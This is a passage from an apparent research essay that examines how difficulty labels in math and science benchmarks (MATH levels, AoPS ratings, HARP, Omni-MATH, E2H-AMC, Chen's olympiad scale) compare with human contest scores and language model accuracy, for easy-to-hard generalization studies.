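Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, also used ARC but made their own difficulty ratings. They divided the questions into several parts, trained a small language model on all but one part, and recorded its errors on the remaining part. They repeated this until every question had a rating, then treated questions with low ratings as easy and high ratings as hard. Like the original split, these ratings are based on a program's failures, but the program is a language model and the ratings distinguish more than two levels of difficulty.

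An experiment with the original split would test whether a model can generalize from questions that simple text matching can answer to questions that text matching can't. This is reasonable to study, but it has little to do with scalable oversight. A teacher who can mark the barometer question can also mark the luster question, so a good result on the Challenge Set wouldn't show that a model can learn to do things its supervisors can't check. A bad result could also be misleading if the model saw one option at a time, because people couldn't answer some of the questions in that format either.

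## MATH levels and mathematics competition tiers

The levels in MATH, from 1 to 5, are meant to describe how hard a problem is for people, unlike the ARC split. The ratings that contest students and coaches give to problems from the AMC, the AIME and the olympiads are meant to do the same, and several newer datasets take their levels from those ratings.

### Levels within each subject

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted MATH's contest problems into seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus. Within each subject, levels range from 1 for the problems people find easiest to 5 for the hardest. They write that the first few problems of an AMC 8 are often level 1 and that AIME problems are level 5.

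"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" says only that its difficulty levels follow AoPS (Art of Problem Solving), a company that publishes contest textbooks and hosts a large online community of contest students. The paper does not explain who graded the problems or how.

Hendrycks and colleagues' two descriptions of the levels aren't quite consistent. If a level is relative to its subject, every subject should have level 5 problems, including prealgebra, which covers arithmetic and simple equations. But if level 5 means "as hard as an AIME problem", prealgebra should have hardly any. They acknowledge that prealgebra is generally easier than precalculus, so the same level presumably represents different difficulty in different subjects.

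AoPS's textbooks give an idea of how large the difference could be. AoPS Wiki's *Competition ratings*, a page that members of the community edit, gives each book a range on a 10-point scale, from its easiest review problems to its hardest challenge problems. MATH's subjects have nearly the same names as seven of the books:

| Subject | Range of the AoPS book |
|---|---|
| Prealgebra | 0.5–1.5 |
| Algebra (introductory) | 0.5–3 |
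| Counting and probability (introductory) | 0.5–3 |
| Number theory (introductory) | 0.5–3 |
| Geometry (introductory) | 0.5–4.5 |
| Intermediate algebra | 1–6 |
| Precalculus | 2–7 |

The hardest problems in the prealgebra book are rated lower than the easiest in the precalculus book. If MATH's levels followed these ranges exactly, a level 5 prealgebra problem would be easier than a level 1 precalculus problem. But the ranges are rough, and MATH's problems come from contests, so the difficulty of its prealgebra and precalculus problems probably overlaps.

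Two contest problems on the same page show the gap at the top. In one, from the 2020 AMC 8, a number is "flippy" if its digits alternate between two different digits, as in 37373, and the task is to count the five-digit flippy numbers divisible by 15. A multiple of 15 ends in 0 or 5. A five-digit flippy number starts and ends with the same digit, which can't be 0, so the number has the form 5b5b5. Its digits add up to 15 + 2b, which must be a multiple of 3, so b is 0, 3, 6 or 9 and the answer is 4. The wiki rates this problem 1.5, the top of the prealgebra range, and a pupil needs only divisibility rules to solve it.

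The other is an AIME problem about the polynomial

P(x) = x + 2x² + … + 23x²³ + 24x²⁴ + 23x²⁵ + … + 2x⁴⁶ + x⁴⁷

The student has to find the distinct zeros of P(x), square each one, and add up the sizes of the imaginary parts of the squares. The key step is factoring P(x) as x(1 + x + … + x²³)², which shows that the zeros are 0 and the 23 complex numbers other than 1 whose 24th power is 1. The imaginary parts of their squares are sines of multiples of 30°, and their sizes add up to 8 + 4√3. Complex numbers and sines are precalculus topics, and this problem is in a block that the wiki rates 6. A prealgebra problem like the first and a precalculus problem like the second could both be level 5 in MATH.

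### The AoPS ratings

The wiki's scale runs from 1, for early AMC problems, to 10, for problems that are generally too hard even for the IMO. It assigns most ratings to blocks of problems, based on the contest and their position in the paper. For example, problems 21 to 25 of the AMC 10 get a 3, and problems 11 to 13 of the AIME get a 5. Position indicates difficulty because contest papers usually start with easy problems and end with hard ones. In an olympiad, the difficulty resets on the second day, so problem 4 is about as hard as problem 1.

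The wiki's editors call the ratings approximate and intend them to help students find contests of similar difficulty. They warn that many ratings are not directly comparable, because contests have different rules and time limits. They ask raters to give more weight to problem-solving than to technical skill, so a problem that requires an advanced course but little ingenuity may get a low rating. They also rate AMC problems as if students had to answer without the five options the contest provides, which can serve as hints. A language model that sees the options therefore has an easier task than the one rated.

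Anyone with contest experience can suggest changes, so the ratings shift over time. In an older copy of the AoPS Wiki page, the main scale rated AIME problem 10 at 5 and problem 13 at 6. The newer copy lowers these ratings to 4 and 5, but its separate list of contests still gives 5 and 6. The rating of one example problem, number 7 from the 2017 AIME II, also fell from 3.75 to 3.5.

Rating by position can also give one problem two ratings. According to the AoPS Wiki, the AMC 10 and AMC 12 have shared about half their questions since around 2020, and a shared question can appear up to three places later in the AMC 10 than in the AMC 12. One of the wiki's examples was number 24 on the 2019 AMC 10B, a position rated 3 on the main scale, and number 22 on the 2019 AMC 12B, a position rated 4. The wiki lists the problem as an example of a 4, but a dataset that took it from the AMC 10 and rated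 it by position would record a 3.

### HARP and Omni-MATH

HARP, a dataset from 2024, contains 5,409 problems from the American national contests, including the AMC, its predecessors, the AIME and the two national olympiads. A program can check the answers to 4,780 of them. HARP sorts its problems into six difficulty levels derived from the AoPS ratings.

HARP's levels seem to follow the wiki's whole-number ratings from 1 to 6. For example, number 23 of the 2023 AMC 12 is at level 4, and the wiki rates that position 4. The hardest level has 197 problems with checkable answers and probably consists of the last three problems of each AIME, minus a few. The older copy of the wiki page rates exactly those problems 6. The AIME began in 1983 and has had two papers a year since 2000, so by 2024 there were 67 papers and 201 such problems.

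Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) built *Omni-MATH*, a dataset of 4,428 harder problems from contests around the world. They left out the AMC and AIME, so it overlaps little with HARP. Just over half of the problems (2,281) come from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). For contests with a rating on the wiki, they copied that rating. For other contests, they gave GPT-4o the wiki's ratings and examples, along with the problem, its solution and its source, and asked for a rating in steps of half a point. Some ratings, such as 4.75, are finer than that and presumably come from the wiki.

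The levels in Omni-MATH therefore mix the wiki editors' judgments with a language model's guesses at their judgments. Gao and colleagues support the levels by noting that the ratings put the contests in much the same order as five tiers they had drawn up earlier. But they had used the same wiki page to draw up the tiers, so this agreement is partly circular. They also found that language models generally solve fewer problems at higher levels.

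Other researchers have since asked language models to rate problems that have no known place in a contest. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) includes a prompt that tells the model to act as an experienced olympiad coach and give a whole number from 1 to 10 "based on the AoPS" standard. *Less is More Tokens* (2025) uses a similar prompt. Both prompts put AIME problems 10 to 12 at level 5, as the older copy of the wiki does, so a model that follows them would rate some AIME problems a point higher than the newer scale does.

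Models may also avoid extreme ratings. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) reports that language models' ratings of problems typically formed a bell curve. The ratings in Omni-MATH have roughly this shape, while those in HARP do not. Omni-MATH's curve could reflect its mix of contests, but it could also be partly due to GPT-4o.

Levels from HARP and Omni-MATH are not necessarily interchangeable, even though both go back to the same wiki page. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) combines 310 problems from HARP with 4,585 from Omni-MATH and re-rates them all on a common scale from 1 to 9. Many of the HARP problems ended up at 6 or 7, although HARP's own levels stop at 6.

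### Ratings for single olympiad problems

A block rating can't distinguish between two problems that had the same position in different years. Evan Chen, a coach of the American IMO team, rates olympiad problems individually. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, covers every IMO and USAMO since 2000 and several other olympiads and selection tests. The scale goes from 0M to 60M in steps of 5, but few problems get more than 50M:

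- **5M** is the easiest rating that is suitable for the IMO.
- **25M** fits comfortably as problem 2 or 5, the middle problem of an IMO day.
- **40M** is too hard for the middle position.
- **50M** describes the hardest problems ever used at the IMO, which perhaps fewer than five contestants solve.
- **55M and 60M** are unsuitable for a timed exam, often because the solution is too long.

Within a single day's IMO paper, a problem's position is a good guide to its relative difficulty, as measured by Chen's ratings. Over the 25 IMOs from 2000 to 2024, the ratings average 9.6M for problems 1 and 4, 23.6M for problems 2 and 5, and 38.4M for problems 3 and 6. On 40 of the 50 exam days, each problem is rated higher than the one before.

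A problem's position is less reliable for comparing problems from different years. Ratings range from 5M to 45M for the middle problems and from 25M to 50M for the last ones. Problem 2 was rated 5M in 2000 but 45M in 2011, when it was rated harder than problem 3 (40M). Checking position against these ratings also makes it look somewhat more reliable than it is, because Chen defines many of the ratings by the position a problem would suit.

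Chen stresses that the ratings are personal opinions and jokingly calls them "a whole lot of nonsense". He consults contest score statistics but doesn't let them override his own experience of solving a problem. Lengthy details and common pitfalls raise a rating, even if the main idea is easy to find.

More fundamentally, a difficulty rating has to assume some prior knowledge. Chen rates problems for well-trained students. For example, he treats the AM-GM inequality, a standard result about averages, as something everybody knows, although many IMO contestants arrive without having learned it. He also quotes the olympiad trainer Arthur Engel, who said that an impossible problem becomes trivial for a student who has solved a related one in training. A language model may have seen solutions to thousands of related problems, so ratings meant for well-trained students could be far off for the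 model on some problems.

### Lining up the scales

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compared models on the AIME, USAMO and IMO by combining the AoPS ratings for the AIME with three bands of MOHS ratings for the two olympiads. The table below adds HARP and MATH. The HARP column is based on the assumption that HARP's levels follow the whole-number ratings, and the MATH column uses the two reference points from Hendrycks and colleagues.

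| AoPS rating | Typical problems | HARP level | MATH level | MOHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1.5 | AMC 8 1–20, AMC 10 1–10, AMC 12 1–5 | 1 | Often 1 for the first few AMC 8 problems | – |
| 2–2.5 | AMC 8 21–25, AMC 10 11–20, AMC 12 6–15, AIME 1–3 | 2 | 5 for AIME problems | – |
| 3 | AMC 10 21–25, AMC 12 15–20, AIME 4–6 | 3 | 5 for AIME problems | – |
| 4 | AMC 12 21–25, AIME 7–10 | 4 | 5 for AIME problems | – |
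| 5 | AIME 11–13, easiest USAJMO problems | 5 | 5 for AIME problems | – |
| 6 | AIME 14–15, easier USAMO and IMO 1 and 4 | 6 | 5 for AIME problems | – |
| 7 | Easy to medium USAMO and IMO 2 and 5 | – | – | 5M–15M |
| 8 | Harder USAMO and IMO 2 and 5, easiest 3 and 6 | – | – | 20M–35M |
| 9 | Average USAMO and IMO 3 and 6 | – | – | 40M–50M |
| 10 | Problems generally unsuitable even for the IMO | – | – | – |

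The boundaries are approximate. For example, the wiki rates the easier opening problems of the USAMO and IMO at 6, while Epoch AI's bands put all of them at 7 or higher.

The AoPS scale and MOHS agree well on the few problems that both rate individually. The AoPS wiki uses six IMO problems as examples and rates them 7, 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10. Chen rates the same problems 15M, 30M, 35M, 40M, 40M and 50M, which is the same order with one tie. But the wiki's editors may have known Chen's ratings, and they probably chose examples that were easy to place. The last of the six, problem 6 from 2020, is a 10 on the wiki but a 9 in Epoch AI's bands.

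### How hard MATH's hardest problems are

The table shows that level 5 in MATH covers a very wide range of difficulty. AIME problems are all labeled level 5, although their AoPS ratings run from 2 to 6. Level 5 contains 1,324 of the 5,000 test problems, and Epoch AI has used these as a separate benchmark because they are the hardest in MATH.

HARP compares its difficulty levels with MATH's on 781 problems that appear to be in both datasets. Most of the problems at level 5 in MATH, its highest level, are only at level 3 or 4 in HARP. HARP has six levels and reserves the top two for the later AIME problems and others of similar difficulty, so the two datasets could put the problems in much the same order and still give them different numbers. But the comparison does show that most of MATH's level 5 problems are much easier than the hardest contest problems.

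This matters for studies that call levels 4 and 5 of MATH "hard", as Sun and colleagues do. Levels 3 and 4 in HARP correspond roughly to the last ten problems of the AMC 12 and the middle of the AIME. Level 4 problems in MATH are presumably easier than level 5 problems, so most of the "hard" problems in such a study would have AoPS ratings of 4 or less. The "easy" problems, from levels 1 to 3, would mostly have ratings of about 1 to 3. Typical easy and hard problems would then be only about two points apart on a 10-point scale.

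A good result in such a study is evidence that a model can progress from ordinary AMC problems to late AMC and mid-level AIME problems. It is much weaker evidence that the model could progress from there to olympiad problems, which are rated from about 5 up to 9 or 10.

This may not apply to MATH as a whole, because the 781 problems are only about 6% of the dataset and all come from the American contests that HARP covers. MATH also includes problems from other contests, whose levels may compare differently.

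The subject-relative levels cause a separate problem when a study pools all seven subjects, because hard prealgebra problems go in the hard group and easy precalculus problems go in the easy group. Suppose, as an extreme case, that MATH's levels divided the range of each AoPS book into five equal steps. The prealgebra problems in the hard group (levels 4 and 5) would then have ratings of 1.1 to 1.5, while the precalculus problems in the easy group (levels 1 to 3) would all be harder, with ratings of 2 to 5.

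The real overlap is probably smaller, but like other errors in the split, it makes training on easy problems look more effective than it is. Researchers can avoid this by comparing levels within one subject. They could also group problems by contest and position, where these are known, and leave a gap in difficulty between the groups. For example, they could train on problems with AoPS ratings of 1 or 2 and test on the last five problems of the AIME.

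### Predicting levels from the text

If two datasets use "level 4" in the same way, a program that learns to recognise it in one should also recognise it in the other. Helzerman and colleagues tested this with HARP and Omni-MATH. They trained ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting texts into categories, to predict a problem's level from its text and a human-written solution. They used 80% of the problems for training, 10% to choose the best version of the model and 10% for the final test.

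ModernBERT predicted the exact level of 42% to 57% of new problems from the dataset it had trained on, but only 29% to 37% of problems from the other dataset. The lower figures come from a version of the test with 200 problems at each of levels 1 to 6 in both datasets, where random guessing would score 17%. The final test had only about 120 problems per dataset, so each of these figures has a margin of error of 8 or 9 percentage points.

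The average error in the same version of the test shows more clearly what the change of dataset costs:

| Tested on | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.82 levels | 1.07 levels |
| Omni-MATH | 0.60 levels | 0.86 levels |

In both cases, training on the other dataset adds about a quarter of a level to the average error. A classifier trained on Omni-MATH seems to do much worse on HARP because HARP's levels are harder to predict in general. The errors are much larger on the full datasets, at 1.6 to 1.7 levels. Much of the increase occurs because Omni-MATH has problems at levels 7 to 9 and HARP doesn't, so a classifier trained on HARP can never predict those levels.

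Helzerman and colleagues also report that 85% to 95% of predictions from most of the classifiers were within one level of the correct one, and conclude that ModernBERT had learned a coarse notion of difficulty. Some of this success is easy to achieve. With six equally common levels, a program that always answers "3" is within one level half the time, and it would do better on a dataset with a bell-shaped distribution. Still, 85% to 95% is well above that. Such a classifier could separate level 1 from level 6 quite reliably, but an error of one level can put a problem on the wrong side of a split between levels 3 and 4.

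Accuracy may have dropped because the two datasets use the levels differently. GPT-4o assigned some of the levels in Omni-MATH, which could explain a difference. The wiki's ratings may also be inconsistent across contests, and Helzerman and colleagues suggest something like this. But ModernBERT may also have learned to recognise contests by their style. In HARP, a problem's level depends on its contest and position, so a model that can tell an AIME problem from an AMC 8 problem can infer a lot about the level. This would not help with Omni-MATH, which includes neither contest, so accuracy would fall even if both datasets applied the scale perfectly.

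The test therefore can't show that the levels are wrong. On problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, Helzerman and colleagues found that the ratings agree closely with people's scores. To find out whether HARP and Omni-MATH apply the scale consistently, researchers would need to compare the two datasets' levels on the same problems, as they can for the 781 problems that MATH and HARP share. HARP and Omni-MATH share few problems, so someone would have to rate a sample of HARP problems with the method Gao and colleagues used for unlisted contests.

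## Do the labels match how people score?

Contest organisers publish the share of entrants who solved each problem, so researchers can compare the labels on contest problems with actual results. Such figures are scarce for school questions. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, found no accessible records of how people performed on ARC or GSM8K questions, so evidence on school grades has to come from other tests.

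### Problem order and percent correct

The AoPS ratings depend mostly on a problem's contest and position. This assumes that later problems are harder, and they generally are. MAA's *Analysis of the 2011 AMC 10 A Results* lists the percentage of entrants who chose each option. Average percent correct was 54% for problems 1 to 10, 31% for problems 11 to 20 and 8% for problems 21 to 25. The AoPS wiki rates these blocks about 1, 2 and 3, respectively. The rank correlation between a problem's position and its difficulty, as measured by percent correct, was 0.83 on this contest and 0.93 on the AMC 12A of the same year.

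Position is a much less reliable guide to the difficulty of a single problem. On the AMC 10A, 31% of entrants solved number 6, but 71% solved number 12 and 66% solved number 17, the fourth easiest problem. Difficulty can also vary widely within one rating. The wiki rates the first 20 AMC 8 problems 1, but 94% of students solved number 1 and only 23% solved number 8, according to MAA's *Table of Item Difficulty for the 2010 American Mathematics Contest 8*. In the Rasch model, a student with a 50% chance of solving number 8 would have a 98% chance of solving number 1.

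Percent correct is also flawed, because it counts a blank as a failure. According to Art of Problem Solving, the AMC 12 awards 6 points for a correct answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. A blind guess among five options earns 1.2 points on average, so a student with no idea does better on average by leaving the question blank. On the 2011 AMC 10A, 83% of entrants left number 24 blank and 3% solved it.

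Blanks can also change which of two problems looks easier. On the same paper, 40% of students solved number 7 and 34% solved number 9. But 42% left number 9 blank, compared with 7% for number 7. Among those who gave an answer, 59% got number 9 right and only 43% got number 7 right. On number 7, more students chose a tempting wrong option than the correct one.

### Comparing contests with different entrants

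Percent correct isn't comparable between the AMC and the AIME, whose entrants have already done well on the AMC. If every entrant had the average ability of the field, the Rasch model would give a problem's difficulty in terms of the share p who solved it:

difficulty = ability − ln(p / (1 − p))

If 40% of contestants solve a problem, the log-odds of solving it are ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.4. Assuming an average ability of 0 in the AMC and 2 in the AIME, the problem's difficulty is 0.4 if it comes from the AMC and 2.4 if it comes from the AIME.

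The gap of 2 in this example is an assumption, and measuring the real gap requires shared problems or entrants. The AMC 10 and AMC 12 share problems. For example, number 17 on the 2011 AMC 10A appears to be the same as number 8 on that year's AMC 12A. On the AMC 10A, 66% of entrants solved it, compared with 80% on the AMC 12A. By the formula above, this puts the AMC 12 field about 0.7 higher in ability. The AMC and AIME have no problems in common, but nearly every AIME entrant has taken an AMC paper. The MAA could therefore use individual records to link the two, but its published tables give only totals.

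Who chooses to enter also affects scores within a single contest. MAA reports that on one 2011 AMC 10 paper, tenth-graders averaged 70.5 points, ninth-graders 62.4, and students in grade 8 or below 81.3. The youngest group presumably did best because few students that age enter, and those who do are unusually keen. That group had 5,018 students, compared with 35,727 tenth-graders. The "10" in AMC 10 is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary tenth-grader can solve.

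### The E2H-AMC scale

Ding and colleagues put six contests on one scale: the AMC 8, AMC 10, AMC 12, AIME, and HMMT's November and February tournaments. They took percent correct from the MAA's reports and calculated it for HMMT from published results. They left out proofs, problems that make no sense without their answer options, and problems with missing pictures, among others. The resulting dataset, E2H-AMC, has 3,975 problems.

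They then fitted a version of the Rasch model that allows for guessing:

c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here c is the chance that a very weak student gets the problem right anyway. Finally, they rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. They give these four examples, with AoPS ratings for comparison:

| Contest | Problem | E2H-AMC difficulty | AoPS rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 | One person frosts a cupcake every 20 seconds and another every 30 seconds. How many do they frost in 5 minutes? | 0.134 | 1–2 |
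| AMC 12 | A given circle and ellipse cross at several points. What is the area of the polygon with these points as corners? | 0.262 | 1.5–2 |
| HMMT November | For how many pairs of whole numbers a < b from 1 to 57 does a² leave a smaller remainder than b² when divided by 57? | 0.587 | 3.5–5.25 |
| HMMT February | Each row and column of a 16 × 16 table contains at most 4 different integers. How many different integers can the whole table contain? | 0.784 | 5.5–6 |

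The cupcake problem needs only simple arithmetic (15 + 10 = 25). Solving the November problem depends on noticing that the squares of a and 57 − a leave the same remainder when divided by 57. Each pair (a, b) below 57 therefore has a mirror image (57 − b, 57 − a) with the two remainders swapped, so half of the pairs with unequal remainders qualify. No pair with b = 57 qualifies, because 57² leaves no remainder, and the answer is 738.

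Ding and colleagues consider the difficulties consistent with the AoPS ratings. But they also used those ratings to put the different contests on a common scale, so the agreement between contests partly results from that scaling. Percent correct provides independent evidence mainly about the order of problems within a contest.

The dataset page, Hugging Face's *Easy2Hard Bench*, shows how strongly the choice of contest affects the result. About 84% of entrants solved both number 3 on the 2012 AMC 12A and number 5 on the 2016 AIME I, but the first has a difficulty of 0.205 and the second 0.497. In the first 16 problems on the page, the AMC 10 overlaps with the AMC 12, and the AIME with HMMT November, but there are gaps between the AMC and the AIME and between the two HMMT tournaments:

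| Contest | Problems | Range of difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AMC 10 | 4 | 0.19–0.29 |
| AMC 12 | 2 | 0.21–0.35 |
| AIME | 2 | 0.50–0.60 |
| HMMT November | 5 | 0.51–0.61 |
| HMMT February | 3 | 0.72–0.95 |

Sixteen problems are too few to establish the full ranges, but in one case the scale and the AoPS ratings disagree. Only 5% of entrants solved number 24 on the 2018 AMC 10B, yet its difficulty is 0.289, far below the 0.497 of the AIME problem that 84% solved. The wiki's main scale rates both positions 3. The dataset also stores a rating range for each problem, apparently from AoPS, and the AMC problem's range is higher (3.5 to 4.5, compared with 3 to 3.5).

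If average ability is 0 for AMC entrants and 2 for AIME entrants, as assumed earlier, the AMC problem would have a difficulty of 2.9 and the AIME problem 0.3. The AIME problem would be harder only if the gap in average ability exceeded 4.6. The average AIME entrant would then have a 99% chance of solving a problem that half of AMC 10 entrants can solve. That gap seems large, but the AMC 10 allows 3 minutes per problem and the AIME 12, so many students may have failed number 24 for lack of time. Without data that link the contests, it is hard to say which problem is harder.

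The scale also has smaller weaknesses. Ding and colleagues assume that a contest's entrants are equally able every year. Some of the HMMT percentages are for teams, which can solve problems that none of their members would solve alone. Students saw answer options on the AMC, but E2H-AMC removes them, so its difficulties are for a slightly easier version of each problem than the one a language model receives.

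Ratings from people who attempt problems from several contests would provide a better link. Po-Shen Loh's *AMC & AIME Problems by Difficulty* rates every AMC 8, AMC 10, AMC 12 and AIME problem from people's attempts on one website, using a system similar to chess ratings. Visitors can search by concept or difficulty, so they need not attempt problems in contest order. Users of a training site are not typical students, but their attempts at least allow a comparison of the same person's results on AMC and AIME problems.

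### Scores on the Putnam

The strongest published agreement between a contest label and people's scores comes from the Putnam. Helzerman and colleagues collected 360 Putnam problems with AoPS ratings of 7, 8 or 9, along with contestants' past scores. Contestants scored lower on higher-rated problems, with a correlation of −0.80 between rating and score, which is high for a label with only three values. Language models' results on the same problems were almost unrelated to the rating.

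All 360 problems come from one contest, so the result supports the wiki's ordering of Putnam problems but not its claim that a Putnam 7, for example, is about as hard as an olympiad 7. The wiki rates Putnam problems by position, giving a 7 to the first two in each half of the contest, an 8 to the middle two and a 9 to the last two. The correlation therefore mostly tests how well the organisers predicted which problems students would find hard, and they evidently predicted this well.

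Ratings and scores are also not fully independent. Students who work through a test in order reach the last problems with little time left, so a problem would probably get lower scores at the end of a test than at the start. Raters may also have seen the scores, for example through AoPS's page on the AMC 12, which links to statistics for past contests. To separate these effects, researchers could give students the same problems in random order with plenty of time.

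The label is still useful for easy-to-hard studies. A researcher who wants problems that few people solve can be fairly confident of getting them by choosing late Putnam problems. But the correlation would be weaker evidence for ratings of problems without a known position, such as GPT-4o's ratings in Omni-MATH.

### The human test of MATH

MATH has much less human data. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 random problems from its test set to six university students, who had one hour and had to calculate by hand:

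| Participant | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Dislikes mathematics | 8 |
| Is indifferent to mathematics | 13 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 |
| Likes mathematics | 15 |
| Had a perfect AMC 10 score and attended the USAMO several times | 18 |
| Won three IMO gold medals | 18 |

These scores, from 40% to 90%, show roughly how hard the dataset is as a whole. They are imprecise because each is based on only 20 problems, so a score of 40% is compatible with a true rate of about 19% to 64% on the full test set. The scores also depend on the time limit. The students had three minutes per problem, the same pace as in the AMC 10. The IMO medalist lost points only through small arithmetic errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an expert with enough time could solve every problem.

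The 20-problem test can't show whether the levels are right. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report scores by level, and only about five of the problems would be from level 5. Sun and colleagues split the dataset between levels 3 and 4, but the test can't confirm that people find level 4 harder than level 3.

Hendrycks and colleagues collected 120 answers in total, and a more informative test would need far more. Suppose 60% of students can solve a typical level 3 problem and 50% can solve a typical level 4 problem. Researchers would need about 400 answers at each level to detect this difference reliably, and more if the problems within a level vary a lot.

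### Is a school year a constant step?

For school grades, the closest substitute for percent correct is research on how much pupils' test scores rise in a year. Hill, Bloom and colleagues calculated the yearly rise from national samples for seven standardised reading tests and six mathematics tests in *Empirical Benchmarks for Interpreting Effect Sizes in Research* (2007). Bloom, Hill and colleagues added science, the subject ARC covers, in *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions* (2008).

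The researchers divided the difference between the average scores of adjacent grades by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores vary within a grade. On one reading test, the average rose from 550 at the end of kindergarten to 614 at the end of first grade, with a standard deviation of about 46. The gain was therefore 64/46, or about 1.4 standard deviations.

The last column of the table below shows the chance that a random pupil from the higher grade outscores a random pupil from the lower one in science. It is calculated from the science gains, assuming that scores follow a bell curve, and would be 50% if the grades were identical.

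| Grades | Reading gain | Mathematics gain | Science gain | Chance that the older pupil scores higher in science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K–1 | 1.52 | 1.14 | – | – |
| 1–2 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 66% |
| 2–3 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 63% |
| 3–4 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 60% |
| 4–5 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 61% |
| 5–6 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 58% |
| 6–7 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 58% |
| 7–8 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 57% |
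| 8–9 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 56% |
| 9–10 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 55% |
| 10–11 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 54% |
| 11–12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 51% |

A school year does not represent the same amount of progress at every grade. An English education foundation, citing a 1981 book by Glass, gave teachers the rule of thumb that a year's progress is about one standard deviation. *How Much Academic Growth?* (Glass, 2020) reproduces a letter about this rule. The rule fits the step from first to second grade in reading and mathematics, but by middle school the yearly gains are about a quarter to a third of that. *Benchmarks for Expected Annual Academic Growth for Students in the Bottom Quartile* reports a similar decline among weaker pupils.

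The AMC 8 shows a similar overlap between grades. MAA's *2009 Report for All Participants* counts how many students in each grade got each score. In the two largest groups, presumably eighth- and seventh-graders, the most common scores were 10 and 9 out of 25, respectively. A random student from the first group would outscore one from the second about 55% of the time, counting a tie as half. That is close to the 57% for science, although the AMC 8 students took part because they or their schools chose to.

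All of this describes pupils rather than the questions that difficulty labels apply to. But if examiners write each grade's questions for that grade's typical pupil, the questions should get harder at about the rate pupils improve. ARC's grades would then be unevenly spaced in difficulty. The science gains add up to 0.77 from grade 3 to grade 5 and 0.81 from grade 5 to grade 8, so difficulty should rise nearly as much over the first two years as over the next three.

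Question difficulty probably also varies much more within a grade than the average changes from one grade to the next. If a grade 7 test suits pupils from one standard deviation below the average to one above, that range is about eight times the gain from grade 7 to grade 8. Grade labels should therefore separate easier questions from harder ones poorly when the grades are adjacent and better when they are far apart. Hase and colleagues compared questions from grades 3 to 5, mostly grade 5, with questions from grade 8. A random eighth-grader would outscore a random fifth-grader in science about 72% of the time, so the two sets of questions probably differ in average difficulty but overlap a good deal.

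The small gains in high school are harder to interpret. Bloom and colleagues point out that standardised tests may contain too little advanced material to measure what older students learn. The same gain in points on the test publishers' scales may also represent different amounts of learning at different ages.

Selection affects these figures too. In two large school districts, Bloom and colleagues compared the gap in average scores between adjacent grades with the progress of the same students over a year. The two measures were mostly similar, but from grade 9 to grade 10 the reading gap was 0.66 in one district and 0.36 in the other, while students followed over that year gained only 0.42 and 0.08. Weaker students had probably dropped out, which raised the grade 10 average.

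The tests end at grade 12, so they don't measure the step from high school to college, which the MMLU comparison depends on. That step would be hard to measure because only some high school students go on to college, and fewer still take college physics. The same kind of selection makes it hard to compare the AMC with the AIME.

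## Do the labels match where language models fail?

The evidence on language models seems contradictory. When researchers average a model's results over all questions with the same label, accuracy usually falls as the label rises. But when they measure each question's difficulty for models, they find almost no relation to its school grade or course level.

### Average accuracy at each level

Hase and colleagues tested Llama-2-70b with ten worked examples in the prompt. Its accuracy on ARC fell as school grade rose, and on MMLU it did worse on college questions than on high school questions. The drop on ARC was small. The model answered 92% of all ARC questions correctly and 86% to 90% of the hard ones, whether Hase and colleagues defined "hard" by grade, by expert rating or by the kind of thinking required.

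Contest levels make a much bigger difference. Yue, Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *HARP*, gave the 4,780 problems with checkable answers to ten models, without worked examples. This table shows the percentage that each model solved:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66.1 | 50.9 | 29.5 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.7 | 64.0 | 41.6 | 21.8 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
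| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 72.0 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 31.8 | 15.2 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5 | 70.6 | 56.4 | 37.6 | 19.3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.1 | 58.6 | 41.1 | 22.1 | 11.7 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 60.7 | 42.4 | 20.9 | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| o1-mini | 87.1 | 80.9 | 76.7 | 67.6 | 52.8 | 41.1 |
| o1-preview | 85.2 | 75.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 | 40.1 | 21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.0 | 51.4 | 35.5 | 25.7 | 26.9 | 27.9 |
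| Llama 3.1 405B | 71.0 | 58.3 | 45.3 | 34.1 | 35.5 | 38.1 |

For eight of the ten models, accuracy falls with each increase in level. The other two, both Llama models, get worse up to level 4 and then improve slightly. Yue and colleagues suspect that Llama's training data included the hardest problems, which are all on the public AoPS wiki. On these problems, the Llama models often switched to the right answer without giving any reason. They could not confirm this without access to the training data, but memorised answers would make a difficulty label look wrong even if it were accurate.

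The results for the o1 models probably have the opposite bias. These models reason at length before they answer, and Yue and colleagues limited them to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem and counted unfinished answers as wrong. o1-preview failed to finish 64% of the level 6 problems, compared with 1% at level 1. Of the problems it finished, it solved 86% at level 1 and 61% at level 6, a drop of 25 points. With unfinished answers counted as wrong, the drop was 63 points. The problems it finished were presumably the easier ones, so with unlimited tokens the drop would probably have been between these two figures.

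### The difficulty of single questions

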